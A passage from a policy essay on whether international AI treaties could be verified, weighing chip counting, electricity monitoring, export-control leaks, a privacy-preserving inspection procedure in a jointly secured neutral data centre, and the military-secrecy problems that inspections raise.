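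Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea that an agreement could be checked. They write that states compete over computing time on advanced chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with no change in the equipment that an inspector could see.

They are right that a list of equipment does not show how anyone uses it. Their argument is also strong for model weights, since a stolen or secretly copied model fits on a few drives, but it is weakest for computing time. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip can perform only a limited number of operations in a day. Inspectors can therefore establish that a data centre lacked the spare capacity for a large training run without knowing whether it was producing legal briefs or phishing messages. Electricity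 use is less useful alone, but it can expose a false declaration, as when a supposedly idle building draws 45 megawatts.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States to deny China advanced hardware, including cloud access and the chips "already in the wild". Washington would therefore have to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what a treaty inspector would need to know.

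Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of leaks is a better argument. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show that chip records have gaps, though tracking that both governments supported would face fewer obstacles than controls that one of them wants to defeat. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the hardware chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, so chip tracking may be useful only for a limited time, even before efficiency gains weaken it.

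A writer in Lawfare, drawing on the Oxford study, takes a middle position, that checking AI agreements is possible but "not trivial". This fits the evidence for large data centres, but Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism is much closer to the truth for weapons.

### What inspectors might learn

Inspections can also expose secrets, so even a government that doesn't intend to cheat may refuse them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a scheme reasonable for road-traffic figures may be impractical for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola. A military data centre could hold intelligence, war plans and models trained to find weaknesses in the inspectors' own country. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has called for ways to verify claims about frontier AI without undermining confidentiality, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

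Harack and colleagues propose a procedure that would reveal as little as possible:

1. Equipment in the inspected country's data centre produces commitment codes for the models, data and programs that it uses.
2. The country sends the encrypted material to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes, then run the inspectors' tests on it. Neither side sees the other's material.
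4. Only a small result comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

The UK's AISI has tried some of the necessary chip features in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. The features would need to be more secure for a treaty, because the attacker could be a major intelligence service with physical access to the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that such an attacker could break current versions. Someone would also have to guard the neutral data centre, which would hold both countries' most valuable AI and be an extraordinary target for spies.

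Chip locations would be less sensitive to disclose than the models themselves, but a rival could use them to choose targets for sabotage or missiles. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each of those countries could retaliate after an attack, and a state whose only advanced AI cluster had been destroyed might have no equivalent way to do so.

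If governments exempted military sites to avoid the problem, a cheat would move its forbidden run to one, where the 5 megawatts it needed by the third year would be easy to accommodate. Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. For armed forces that cannot accept a fixed location, they want researchers to explore sealed data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and then monitor after the army moved them to an undisclosed place.

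States could also delay inspectors' access to records until the information had lost some of its military value. That would be a reasonable concession for a navy's patrol schedule, but a year-old record of AI research might describe systems several generations behind those in use by then. Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning implies that such a lag does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint.
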